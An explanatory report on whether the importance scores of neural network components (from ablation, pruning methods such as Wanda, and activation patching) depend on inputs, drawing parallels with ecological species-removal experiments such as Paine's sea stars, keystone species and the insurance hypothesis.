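# Does the importance of a neural network's components depend on its inputs?

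## What is an importance score?

A neural network is a calculation whose results depend on numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. A large language model has billions of them. Researchers who want to shrink such a model, or find out how it produces some behaviour, usually start by asking which parts matter. They answer with an importance score, a number for how much a part contributes to a chosen measure of the model's behaviour. They usually calculate it by removing the part, running the model on a set of inputs and seeing how much worse the output becomes.

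Engineers use these scores for pruning, or deleting low-scoring parts so that the model costs less to run. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained models work internally, use them to find the parts responsible for a behaviour, such as refusing a harmful request. Both groups measure a score on some inputs and then rely on it for others. Ecologists, who score a species by removing it from a site, had trouble applying scores from one site to others long before language models existed.

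### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this list the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the token's starting values and everything the earlier layers have added.

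An attention head moves information between tokens by taking values from one token's stream and adding a transformed version to another's. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its own output, so it is natural to talk about removing one. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for experiments, has twelve layers with twelve heads each. A feed-forward block (also called an MLP) follows the heads and works on each token separately. Its units, called neurons, each take a weighted sum of the incoming values, pass it through a simple nonlinear function and add a weighted version of the result to the stream.

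Many recent models replace the single feed-forward block with a set of parallel blocks called experts, plus a router that picks a few of them for each token. Among the models in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128 experts per layer and GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32. DeepSeek-V4-Flash activates 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). An expert that the router doesn't pick adds nothing to that layer's output for that token, so deleting it there changes nothing. The design therefore guarantees that an expert's importance varies with the input. In the first few layers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a fixed function of the token's identity picks the experts.

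In this report, a component is any part of a network that researchers can remove or alter separately, such as a weight, a neuron, an attention head, an expert or a whole layer. Ablation means replacing a component's output with another value to see what changes.

### From one input to an average

Take a single input x, say a passage with its last word missing. The loss on x is a number for how badly the model does, normally the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right token. The ablation effect of a component A on x is a subtraction:

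effect(A, x) = loss on x without A − loss on x with A

If the intact model gives the right word a probability of 0.5 and the model without A gives it 0.25, the effect is log 2, or about 0.69. Effects can also be negative. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses attention heads that consistently lower performance on the task under study, so that disrupting them improves it.

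The importance score is the average of these effects over an input distribution D, which is a population of inputs together with how often each kind turns up:

importance(A, D) = average of effect(A, x) over inputs x drawn from D

Averaging over inputs can give very different components similar scores. A component that does nothing on any input gets a score of zero. A component that matters a great deal on one input in ten thousand gets a score close to zero, and so does one whose help on some inputs cancels its harm on others.

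This matters mainly under distribution shift, when the inputs a model receives later differ from D, the inputs used for the measurement. Someone might measure importance on English web pages and then use the model on Polish legal letters. The kinds of input might also stay the same while their proportions change. Heimersheim and Nanda write that experiments that overwrite a model's internal values support claims only about its behaviour on the prompt distributions tested.

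### Weight size, Wanda and ablation

Some importance scores need no ablation experiment. Magnitude pruning uses one that also needs no data. It scores each weight by its absolute size and deletes the smallest. This score can't depend on the network's inputs, but a weight's contribution does, because the weight multiplies an incoming value (an activation). A small weight on a large activation can contribute more than a large weight on a small one.

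*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a neuron that has two inputs, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 2, while x₁ is typically around 40 and x₂ around 1. Magnitude pruning deletes the smaller weight, w₁, which removes a term of about 20 and keeps a term of about 2. If x₁ were also around 1, deleting w₁ would be the right choice. Input sizes do differ this much in language models. Once a model passes roughly 6 billion parameters, a few dimensions of its internal state grow to about 100 times the typical size.

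The remedy Sun and colleagues propose, called Wanda, scores the weight from input j to output i as

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂

The second factor is the norm of input j's activations, which is the square root of the sum of their squares over a small sample of text called the calibration set. Wanda then compares the scores of the weights feeding each output neuron and deletes the lowest-scoring fraction. Sun and colleagues calibrated on 128 sequences of web text and deleted half the weights in the linear layers of LLaMA-7B. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, but only to 7.26 with Wanda. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026), on compressing a Polish language model, still includes Wanda among the approaches to know.

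Calibration text contributes only one number per input channel to the Wanda score, the channel's norm. When Sun and colleagues compared only weights that share an input, Wanda and magnitude pruning removed exactly the same ones, because the norm was the same for every weight being compared. Wanda also needs very little text, and a single calibration sequence gave a perplexity of 7.66. That result doesn't show what effect a different kind of text would have.

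The Wanda score is a kind of ablation score. Setting Wᵢⱼ to zero changes output i by Wᵢⱼ times the activation for each token, and the Wanda score is the overall size of that change across the calibration set. It therefore measures the effect only on the very next neuron, whereas a full ablation score measures the effect on the prediction, after every later layer. Inputs affect the full score at each stage, because they determine both what the component would have computed and what the rest of the network does without it.

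Full ablation takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own runs of the model. Another family of methods takes less compute by using gradients, the slope of the output with respect to a component's value. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, developed one such method, conductance, and defined it for a single input or a set of inputs. They also explain that the slope alone can mislead because a network can saturate, leaving the slope near zero even for a unit that is crucial to the output.

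### What to put in the component's place

The later layers of a network need some value where the component's output used to be. "Without A" therefore always means "with something else in place of A", and somebody has to choose the something. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define the main options:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over D.
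- Resample ablation uses the output that the component produced on another input, drawn at random from D.
- Optimal ablation, their own proposal, uses whichever single constant gives the ablated model the lowest average loss on D. They search for it by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an activation of zero has no special meaning. A component that outputs 50 on every input carries no information about the input, yet zeroing it may severely degrade the model's performance, because the later layers were trained with that 50 present. Mean ablation would change nothing, because the component's mean output is also 50. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) stress in *The Hydra Effect* that mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many different activations.

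Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of harm that replacing a component's output can do. Deletion removes whatever information the output carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one or receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training. An importance score is supposed to measure deletion. In their smallest example, a model must tell two inputs apart and relies entirely on component A to do it. Without A's information, a sensible model would put half its probability on each label, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If A's output on the same input is instead replaced with its output on the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

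Optimal ablation can never give a larger score than the other three methods. Any replacement chosen without reference to the input gives a loss that is an average of the losses from individual constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. The optimal constant discards just as much information about the input as the other replacements do, so any excess in another method's score must come from spoofing.

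That excess made up most of the score when Li and Janson ablated the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". For the median component, the optimal-ablation score was 11.1% of the zero-ablation score, 33.0% of the mean-ablation score and 17.7% of the resample-ablation score. The ranking of the components also depended on the ablation method. Li and Janson compared each method's scores with those from a more careful swap, in which the replacement comes from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

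The optimal figure is still not necessarily the true one. Li and Janson concede that some spoofing may remain, that a tuned constant might activate mechanisms the intact model never used for the task, and that nobody has an entirely precise definition of importance to check the figure against.

In some other cases, the choice between zero and mean ablation matters very little. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), ablating the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most tied to a set of school maths problems cut performance by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a gap well within the spread between random samples of the test. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) offers a reason. In five models, average activations are very close to zero, so the two methods are nearly the same intervention, and the drops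 they caused across grammar tests correlated at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Agreement between the two methods in one model is therefore poor evidence that they will agree in another.

Even with a well-chosen replacement, an ablation score may measure something other than the component's content. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) paired each mean ablation in several image classifiers with a scrambled version, a disturbance of the same size at the same place but with its channels shuffled. In MambaVision-T the real and scrambled versions did almost equal damage, with a pooled difference between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points of accuracy. The difference is small partly because removing any one block of this model lowers accuracy by only about a third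 of a point on average. In another classifier, DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the scrambled one. So a high ablation score can mean that a component computes something the model needs, or that the network is sensitive to disturbance there.

The inputs also affect the score through the replacement value. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) observes that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen distribution. If every prompt in D is in English, a component's average output still encodes that the text is English, so a component that only detects the language will appear unimportant. If some French prompts are added to D, its score may rise, even on the same English sentences.

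### What else the number depends on

An importance score depends on the inputs, the replacement value, the measure of behaviour, and which other components are present.

A component's importance score can change with how the model's output is measured, even if the model stays the same. A transformer computes a raw number for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They generally trust the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers more than probability. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) scored one experiment on factual recall in GPT-2 XL both ways. The relative effect at the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 by probability and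 1.22 by logit difference. Accuracy is an even coarser measure, because a component can contribute a lot without ever changing an answer from right to wrong.

A component's importance score also depends on what the ablated model's predictions are compared with. Li and Janson use the intact model's predictions, while many others use the true labels. Suppose a component only adds noise, changing the predictions without making them better or worse on average. It scores zero when the comparison is with the labels, but above zero when it is with the intact model's predictions. The right comparison depends on whether the aim is to explain the model or to keep it useful.

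A component's score also depends on the other components. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an answer. Ablating one has no effect while the other is present, but if the other is already gone, the network loses the answer. Something similar happens in real networks, where the remaining components change in ways that partly compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Kousar and Zia found that removing all the blocks of one type from their MambaVision models did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the sum of the single-block scores.

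Kousar and Zia also remark that researchers often leave the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution implicit. An experimenter can fix and report the first two, but the inputs are harder to fix because they change once people use the model. If a component's effect hardly varied from one input to another, leaving out the reference distribution D would be harmless shorthand, like quoting the boiling point of water without the air pressure. If the effect varies a lot, "this head is unimportant" may not mean anything definite until someone specifies the inputs.

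## What did ecologists learn by removing species?

Ecologists have run ablation experiments on living communities since at least the 1960s. They remove a species from a patch of shore, lake or grassland, leave a similar patch alone, and see what else changes. In the best known experiment, the presence of a sea star species determined which other species could live on a stretch of rock. When other researchers tested the same species elsewhere, its effect was sometimes just as large and sometimes too small to detect.

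### Paine's sea stars

On the rocky Pacific shores of North America, mussels, barnacles and seaweeds compete for space to attach. The ochre sea star, *Pisaster ochraceus*, eats many of the animals there. Robert Paine, a zoologist at the University of Washington, thought this predation stopped any one species from taking over the rock. In June 1963 he began removing the sea stars from a stretch of shore about eight metres long and two metres from top to bottom at Mukkaw Bay, Washington. He kept that stretch free of sea stars and left the one next to it alone as a control. From time to time he counted the larger invertebrates and the seaweeds along lines across both.

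*Food Web Complexity and Species Diversity* (Paine, 1966) reported that the control stretch looked the same as before. On the cleared stretch, acorn barnacles had taken 60 to 80% of the space by September. By the following June, small, fast-growing mussels and gooseneck barnacles were crowding out the acorn barnacles. Most of the seaweeds had disappeared or were disappearing, and the chitons and larger limpets, which graze on the rock, had moved away. The number of species fell from 15 to 8. Paine expected mussels to end up with most of the rock, though the community was still changing when he published.

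The sea star doesn't eat some of the species that declined, including a sponge and the sea slug that browses on it. They declined because the mussels took their space. An observer who only watched sea stars feeding would have missed this effect, and might also have misjudged which prey mattered. The sea stars ate many barnacles, but got only about a third as many calories from them as from either the mussels or one species of chiton.

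The experiment had only one cleared stretch and one control, and its description takes up about a page. Most of the paper compares food webs in Washington, the Gulf of California and Costa Rica. The Costa Rican shore had no such sea star and the fewest species, but it differs from the other two in many other ways. *Revisiting Paine's 1966 Sea Star Removal Experiment, the Most-Cited Empirical Article* (Lafferty and Suchanek, 2016) quotes Paine's later description of the paper as "a rush job characteristic of an eager assistant professor". He became confident that the finding was general only after getting a similar result in New Zealand. His sea star removals in Washington ran for 25 years, according to University of Washington Magazine's *Tiny island off Washington coast is a land of discovery*.

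In 2013 a wasting disease began killing sea stars from southern Alaska to Baja California, a much bigger removal than Paine's. Smith, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Keystone interdependence*, found that mussels on California's Monterey Peninsula then grew larger and spread lower down the shore. The epidemic was too widespread to have a control, but the mussels changed as one would expect from Paine's experiment.

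### What makes a species a keystone

Paine introduced the word "keystone" in a short follow-up paper in 1969. He wrote of a predator whose "individual populations are the keystone of the community's structure" (quoted in Mills 1993). The name comes from the central stone that stops an arch from collapsing (Scientific American, *The Man Whose Dynasty Changed Ecology*). Biologists went on to apply the term to sea otters, wolves, grey whales and many other species, and it became less and less clear what counted as a keystone species.

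Power, Tilman and colleagues (1996), in *Challenges in the Quest for Keystones*, a group that included Paine, offered the definition that ecologists still commonly cite. A keystone species is one whose effect on its community is large, and also disproportionately large for its abundance. To put a number on this they defined an index called community importance:

CI = [(t_N − t_D) / t_N] × (1/p)

Here t_N is the value of a measurable trait of the intact community, such as the number of species or the amount of plant growth, and t_D is its value after the species is removed. The abundance term, p, is usually the species' biomass before the removal divided by the combined biomass of all the other species. The part in square brackets is the ablation effect as a fraction of t_N. Dividing by p turns it into an effect per unit of abundance.

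In Paine's counts, t_N = 15 and t_D = 8, so the bracket is 7/15, or about 0.47, meaning that the community lost nearly half its species. Paine didn't report p, but if the sea stars weighed 2% as much as everything else on the rock, CI would be 0.47/0.02, or about 23. A CI of 1 would mean that the effect was proportional to abundance, so the sea stars' effect would be about 23 times what their share of the biomass would suggest.

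If a seaweed weighs 60% as much as everything else, and removing it takes the count from 15 species to 6, the loss is larger, at 0.6, but CI is only 1. Power and colleagues call such a species dominant. Their examples are trees, giant kelp, prairie grasses and reef-building corals, which matter a great deal because they are so abundant. Ecologists can identify dominant species by their abundance, but finding a keystone species usually takes an experiment.

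Power and colleagues require a keystone to have a large total effect (the part in square brackets) as well as a high CI. Dividing by a tiny p can produce a high CI even when the effect is trivial. They imagine a cold virus that makes wildebeest sneeze. It weighs almost nothing, so its CI could be huge even if the savannah would be much the same without it. A distemper virus that kills lions, however, might qualify as a keystone. They give no numerical cut-off for either requirement and say the right thresholds may differ from one trait to another.

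*Quantifying variation in the strengths of species interactions* compares four measures of how strongly a predator affects its prey, using simulated and published data. The choice of measure strongly affected whether a community seemed to contain keystone species and which interactions seemed most important.

### The same sea star on other shores

In *The Keystone Species Concept*, Menge and colleagues (1994) tested whether the sea star *Pisaster* is as important elsewhere. They worked at one wave-exposed and one sheltered location at each of two sites on the Oregon coast, Boiler Bay and Strawberry Hill. They moved mussels in clumps of 50 into large plots with or without sea stars and recorded how many survived. In the same plots, they marked out patches and tracked which species recolonised them. They ran these experiments in 1990 and 1991, and measured every month for four years how fast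 young mussels arrived and grew.

All the transplanted mussels died within two weeks at Strawberry Hill, an exposed site, but this took more than a year at Boiler Bay, which is sheltered. Removing the sea stars had a detectable effect on recolonisation only at Strawberry Hill. Mussels took over the space there within nine months, but whelks, which are predatory snails, became larger and more numerous and stopped the advance after 14 months.

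The team described three different situations:

- On wave-exposed headlands, sea stars were strong keystone predators.
- In a sheltered cove, predation was weaker, and sea stars shared it with whelks and perhaps other predators.
- At a sheltered site that sand regularly buried, no predator had much effect.

Power and colleagues point out that some of these contrasting locations were only tens of metres apart. In their explanation, sea stars can be decisive only where mussels would otherwise take over the rock. If few young mussels arrive and they grow slowly, mussels won't take over even when nothing is eating them. A sea star in such a place may still eat mussels, but removing it may change very little.

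This is consistent with what Paine found. Experiments at four exposed headlands, two in Oregon and two in Washington, gave comparable results, and Menge concluded that keystone predation is probably widespread on that kind of shore. But the sea star is not a keystone predator everywhere it lives.

Power and colleagues list more than a dozen other cases of this kind. Fish in some Californian rivers are keystones after winters with scouring floods but not in drought years. A predatory snail in New England seems to be a keystone in calm water but not in rough water, while a predatory snail in Chile shows the reverse. So a condition that clearly matters, like wave force, can have opposite effects on the importance of two fairly similar animals.

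### Otters, urchins and time

Sea otters are another standard example of a keystone species. They eat sea urchins, which eat kelp, and where otters have disappeared the urchins can strip a reef almost bare. Langendorf, Estes and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic and context-dependent keystone species effects in kelp forests*, compared what happened when otters returned to the west coast of Vancouver Island in Canada and to San Nicolas Island in California, using about 30 years of survey data from each. People had reintroduced otters to Vancouver Island in the 1970s and to San Nicolas in the 1980s, according to ECO Magazine's *The Level of Influence Sea Otters Have on Kelp Forest Recovery*, and urchins had overgrazed most of both study areas when the surveys began.

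Off Vancouver Island, the otters quickly depleted the urchins and the kelp recovered. Around San Nicolas Island, otters, urchins and kelp coexisted at moderate densities for years, and the kelp recovered more slowly.

The northern and southern communities had similar average interaction strengths but changed differently because the strengths varied over time. Langendorf and colleagues found this using a model that let the strength of each interaction change as the community changed. On average over the whole period, the effect of otters on urchins was no stronger in the north, and neither was the effect of urchins on kelp. But the north had a burst of very strong otter predation soon after the animals arrived, and San Nicolas did not. Competition among species in the south also cushioned the otters' effects.

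This is weaker evidence about causes than a removal experiment, because there were only two regions, they differ in many ways, and the interaction strengths are estimates from a model. Its advantage is the time span, since an experiment that stops too early can miss an effect. Power and colleagues describe a desert study of seed-eating kangaroo rats in which strong effects took more than ten years to appear. The funding had run out by then, and the result exists largely because the two scientists carried on anyway.

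### When another predator is missing

Paine had noticed that whelks became 10 to 20 times as dense after he removed the sea stars. He thought the whelks probably slowed the mussels, although they didn't save the other species. *Keystone Predation and Interaction Strength* (Navarrete and Menge, 1996) measured how much the effect of one predator depends on the other. Navarrete and Menge put mussels into four kinds of plot on the Oregon shore, with both predators, only sea stars, only whelks, or neither. They repeated each combination four times in exposed and sheltered habitats at each of two sites.

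Sea stars killed mussels at a high rate everywhere, and whelks made no difference to this. Where sea stars were present, removing the whelks had no important effect on mussel survival. Where sea stars were absent, it did. The following numbers are invented, but they have the same pattern. They give the survivors out of 50 mussels:

| | Whelks present | Whelks removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sea stars present | 5 | 5 |
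| Sea stars removed | 25 | 45 |

Removing the whelks saves 20 mussels if the sea stars are already gone, but none if the sea stars are still there. An experimenter who removes only the whelks might therefore conclude that whelks don't matter. The average of the two effects, 10 mussels, would be wrong in both situations.

In the table's example, removing the sea stars saves 20 mussels if whelks are present and 40 if they aren't. A standard removal experiment, which leaves the whelks in place, would therefore measure half the effect that sea stars have where whelks are absent. The effect is smaller because the whelks eat some of the mussels that the sea stars would have eaten.

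In the real experiment, the total effect of sea stars on mussels was 2 to 10 times that of whelks. Per animal, it was roughly 100 to 1,000 times as large. The per-animal effect of sea stars still varied a lot between sites and between exposed and sheltered places, which Navarrete and Menge attributed partly to sea stars moving around and gathering where there is food. Sea stars killed mussels quickly even in sheltered habitats, which seems slightly at odds with the earlier Oregon results. But killing transplanted mussels is easier than changing what lives on the shore, because what lives there also depends on how many young mussels arrive.

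The whelks had little effect in the intact community partly because the sea stars were suppressing them. Whelk numbers rose within four months of the sea stars' removal, and the whelks were also larger after six. Navarrete and Menge concluded that ecologists should stop calling such predators "redundant species", because the label describes only how they behave while the keystone species is present. The insurance hypothesis extends this idea to changing conditions, under which species that look redundant now may sustain the community later.

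Something similar may have happened on islands in the South Pacific. Large fruit bats called flying foxes carry the seeds of many trees there, and so did several kinds of bird until people wiped them out. Power and colleagues suggest that flying foxes are keystones on the islands that have lost those birds, and probably not where the birds remain. On Guam, where hunters have nearly eliminated the bats as well, researchers looking for seeds dispersed by vertebrates found none. On Samoa, where bats were still abundant, similar searches found far more. The comparison has no experimental control, but it suggests that a species can become a keystone because its competitors have disappeared, even if the species itself hasn't changed.

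### Which diversity?

Ecologists usually cite Paine's experiment to support the claim that predators increase diversity. Lafferty and Suchanek argue that this sea star lowers diversity if one counts everything living on the shore.

Paine's counts of 15 and 8 species were mostly of those living directly on the rock. A thick bed of mussels covers the rock but also provides a lot of new habitat. Other animals and seaweeds attach to the shells, worms live in the mud underneath, and snails and small crustaceans move through the gaps. In the 1970s, Suchanek took 54 samples from mussel beds at four places on the Washington coast, covering 5.4 square metres in all, and found just over 300 species. Where sea stars keep the mussels away, Lafferty and Suchanek put the total at about 45, including the species that live on top of others.

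With those totals, the bracket in the community importance index becomes (45 − 300)/45, or about −5.7. Using the same invented 2% for p as before, CI goes from about +23 to about −280. The sea star passes the test for a keystone either way, but on one count it supports diversity and on the other it suppresses it. (The negative figure can be so large because a community can gain many times its original number of species, but can't lose more than all of them.)

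The exact size of the reversal is doubtful. The figure of 300 pools samples from several places and shore heights, so it isn't a count from one small stretch of rock after sea stars were removed. Species counts also rise with the area searched. Paine's own figures depend a little on who is counting, since Lafferty and Suchanek's table of the species he named gives 18 with sea stars and 8 without. Still, mussel beds plausibly hold many more species than bare rock, and Lafferty and Suchanek don't claim that Paine's observations were wrong.

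Paine replied, in effect, that he had never claimed anything about total diversity. In his 1966 paper, he wrote that he had no data on the smallest animals, and in 1974 he wrote that he was considering only the rock surface and that the community living among the mussels still needed proper study. He wanted to know whether a predator can stop one competitor from monopolising a limited resource. The species competing for rock are the right ones to count for that question, but someone deciding whether to protect sea stars for the sake of biodiversity needs to know total diversity. Lafferty and Suchanek found that only about 1% of the papers citing the experiment specify that it was about species holding space on the rock.

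The choice of prey can matter as much as the choice of diversity measure, because a predator can be decisive for mussels but have almost no effect on snails in the same tide pool. For decades, biologists assumed that *Pisaster* also controlled the numbers of a common tide-pool snail. Smithsonian magazine's *Tide Shifts Against the Concept of a Keystone Species* describes how Sarah Gravem, then a graduate student, came to doubt this. When an algal bloom wiped out a much smaller sea star, *Leptasterias*, in the pools she was studying, the snail population doubled. It hardly changed when wasting disease later struck *Pisaster*.

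### Narrower claims and better predictions

Gillis, Thomsen and Tonkin (2025), in *Keystone Predation*, searched for experiments that had changed the number of predators mainly to test for keystone predation, and found only 25. Ten consistently supported it. In seven, all involving marine animals or seaweeds that stay attached to a surface, the effect varied with wave exposure, temperature or nutrients. The other eight, all involving prey that move around, gave no support.

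These counts are rough because the search picked up only work that used the term "keystone predation", and Gillis and colleagues expect that it missed relevant experiments. An experiment done at one site in one season also can't show whether its result depends on the site or the season, so further tests might give different results for some of the ten clear successes. But some effects do persist when conditions change. In one 30-year grassland study that Gillis and colleagues review, bison increased the number of plant species throughout, including during a two-year drought.

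One response to results like these is to make narrower claims. Paine proposed his 1966 hypothesis for local patterns on rocky shores, though he allowed that it might apply more widely. Menge's 1994 conclusion covered only keystone predation on wave-exposed headlands. Menge told Hakai Magazine that the insights from Paine's long study of a single location were "awesome", but added, "But it's one site." Gillis and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly which prey community they are measuring. Narrower claims are safer, but they don't help much with a shore that nobody has studied.

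Other ecologists have therefore looked for conditions that predict how strong an interaction will be. The traits of the species don't seem to be enough. Menge's team compared 17 examples and found that none of 11 proposed differences reliably distinguished keystone predation from predation shared among several species. The rate at which prey arrive and grow looked more promising. Power and colleagues doubted that traits alone could identify which species interact strongly. They thought ecologists would also need to know how each species' impact changes with disturbance, productivity and the abundance of other species.

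Menge, Blanchette and colleagues (2004), in *Species Interaction Strength*, measured predation on mussels by the sea star *Pisaster* at 14 sites along 1,300 kilometres of the American west coast. The sites fell into three regions with different patterns of upwelling, in which wind pushes surface water out to sea and cold, nutrient-rich water rises to replace it. A published mathematical model predicted that each sea star would have the same effect everywhere, but that the population's total effect would fall as upwelling got stronger, because currents would carry more larvae away from the coast.

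As predicted, predation per individual did not differ between regions. Total predation did not match the prediction. It was about the same in the two regions with substantial upwelling and lower where upwelling was weak. Most of the variation was between sites in the same region, so the researchers could infer fairly little about a particular beach from its region.

Local conditions predicted the strength of predation better. Predation was high where sea stars were dense, and those places often had plenty of plankton for mussels to eat and many young mussels arriving. But two sites had dense sea stars and heavy predation without such a rich supply. Menge and colleagues think this is because sea stars live a long time and their young settle only occasionally, so a beach may still have sea stars from an earlier good year. If so, even complete measurements of present conditions could miss part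 of what makes the predator important there.

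## When does redundancy protect a system from change?

The insurance hypothesis holds that a community with many species is more likely to include some that carry on when others fail, because species react differently to drought, cold or disease. Such species, like the whelks in Oregon, matter more in some circumstances than in others. Yachi and Loreau (1999) first turned this intuition into a general mathematical model in *Biodiversity and ecosystem productivity in a fluctuating environment*.

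### A meadow with wet and dry years

Suppose a meadow has two plant species, and half the years are wet. Species A yields 10 units in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and species B does the reverse. The better species takes over each year, so its yield is the whole meadow's yield.

| Plants in the meadow | Wet year | Dry year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 10 | 2 | 6 |
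| B only | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Removing B causes no loss in a wet year and a loss of 8 units in a dry one. An ecologist who removed B only in wet years would find no effect, however many plots they used, and might well conclude that B is useless. Under the definition of importance used earlier for network components, B's importance is 0 over wet years, 8 over dry years and 4 over an even mixture of the two.

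Average importance also depends on how often dry years occur. If only one year in twenty is dry, B's average importance falls to 0.4, while A's rises to 7.6. B's average doesn't describe any actual year, because removing B either has no effect or reduces the yield by 80%. If dry years come at random, there is about a 60% chance that a ten-year experiment won't include one.

Isbell, Cowles and colleagues (2018) use a nearly identical example in *Quantifying effects of biodiversity on ecosystem functioning across times and places*. They point out that if A takes over completely in wet years, the example tacitly assumes that B can return when the weather turns dry, for instance by recolonising from another site. If B has died out everywhere, the meadow yields 2 in the next dry year.

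### Yachi and Loreau's model

The model covers a group of species that do the same kind of work, such as the plants in a grassland. Each species' productivity at any time is a random number between 0 and 1. Yachi and Loreau draw the species at random from a larger pool, so that the results reflect the number of species and not which ones happen to be there. They then calculate the total in two extreme ways:

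- Under dominance, the most productive species at the time sets the total, as in the meadow.
- Under equivalence, the total is the average of all the species' productivities, as if they didn't interact.

They expect real ecosystems to fall somewhere between the two. In the simplest case, the species fluctuate independently and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The mean under dominance is then n/(n + 1) for n species, and the results for a few values of n are as follows. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and measures how much the total swings over time.)

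| Number of species | Mean, dominance | Standard deviation, dominance | Mean, equivalence | Standard deviation, equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

Productivity becomes steadier in both cases, which Yachi and Loreau call the buffering effect. Average productivity also rises under dominance, which they call the performance-enhancing effect. This rise requires a mechanism that gives more weight to whichever species are doing well at the moment, and competition can provide one. Without such a mechanism, good and bad performances cancel out and the mean stays at 0.5. In the meadow, a fixed half-and-half mix of A and B would yield a steady 6, no better on average than either species alone.

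Both effects depend on the species responding out of step. If all the species rise and fall exactly together, a hundred of them behave like one. The reason they are out of step doesn't matter in the model. They may differ in physiology, one may benefit when a competitor declines, or the differences may be due to chance.

In the model, a species has value as insurance only if it could outperform the others under some conditions. Under dominance, where one species always does worse than another, the worse species adds nothing, and adding more like it wouldn't help.

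Yachi and Loreau call an ecosystem redundant for a process once adding more species no longer improves that process. This takes fewer species when individual species are more erratic. In the most extreme case, each species works perfectly half the time and not at all the other half. With ten such species, at least one is working 99.9% of the time, so an ecosystem that started with a hundred could lose ninety and hardly change. Average performance then drops to 0.97 with five species, 0.75 with two and 0.5 with one. Yachi and Loreau warn that ecosystems with highly variable species, perhaps including some temperate ones, may therefore decline suddenly after a long period in which losing species seemed harmless.

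Testing these ten species one at a time would be misleading. Removing any one of them lowers the average by only about 0.001, so each seems to matter very little, even though the ten together perform the whole function.

### Spare species that fail together

Functional redundancy means that several species can perform the same function. Response diversity means that those species react differently when conditions change. *Combining field experiments and predictive models*, a paper on making intensively managed pastures more resistant to climate change, treats response diversity as a requirement for insurance effects, in which some species maintain a function when others decline.

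Adding a species C to the example shows why. C behaves exactly like A, yielding 10 in wet years and 2 in dry ones. One meadow contains A and C, and another contains A and B. In a wet year, removing A from the first meadow doesn't change its yield, because C still yields 10. Removing A from the second lowers its yield by 8. Wet-year experiments would therefore make the meadow with A and C look much better protected. But in the first dry year, that meadow yields 2, while the meadow with A and B yields 10.

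C is still useful, because it would replace A perfectly if a disease killed only A. But protecting the meadow against drought requires a species that does well in droughts. An experiment that removes species under constant conditions tests only how well the meadow is protected against losing a species.

*The illusion of functional stability* describes the same gap in microbial communities from connected natural and engineered waters. Its index of functional insurance combines the microbes' genetic overlap, which indicates what they could do, with how differently their gene activity responds when the environment varies. Redundancy and insurance diverged, so the number of microbes that carry the genes for a function is a poor guide to whether the function would survive a change.

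### Tests in microcosms and grasslands

When Yachi and Loreau published their model, its experimental support came from aquatic microcosms, which are small communities grown in a laboratory. In one 1997 experiment, researchers varied the number of microbial species in each functional group. Replicate communities were more alike in biomass and density when each group contained more species. This suggests that extra species make a community more predictable, but consistency between replicates isn't quite the same as stability when the environment changes.

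*Contrasted Effects of Diversity and Immigration on Ecological Insurance* reports a more direct test, in which communities of marine bacteria experienced environmental fluctuations. As predicted, the more diverse communities had higher average abundance and production, and their production varied less over time. The experiment did not measure how much the species' requirements differed, so it does not show why these effects occurred.

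Isbell and colleagues (2018) measured the performance-enhancing effect in a real grassland, using 18 years of data from BioCON, an experiment in Minnesota with plots two metres square. They analysed 64 plots with a single species and 24 that had started with all 16 species, and some of each received extra nitrogen. The single-species plots showed how well each species could do alone in a given year, and the mixed plots showed which species dominated. The mixture gains from insurance if species tend to dominate in the years when they would also do best alone.

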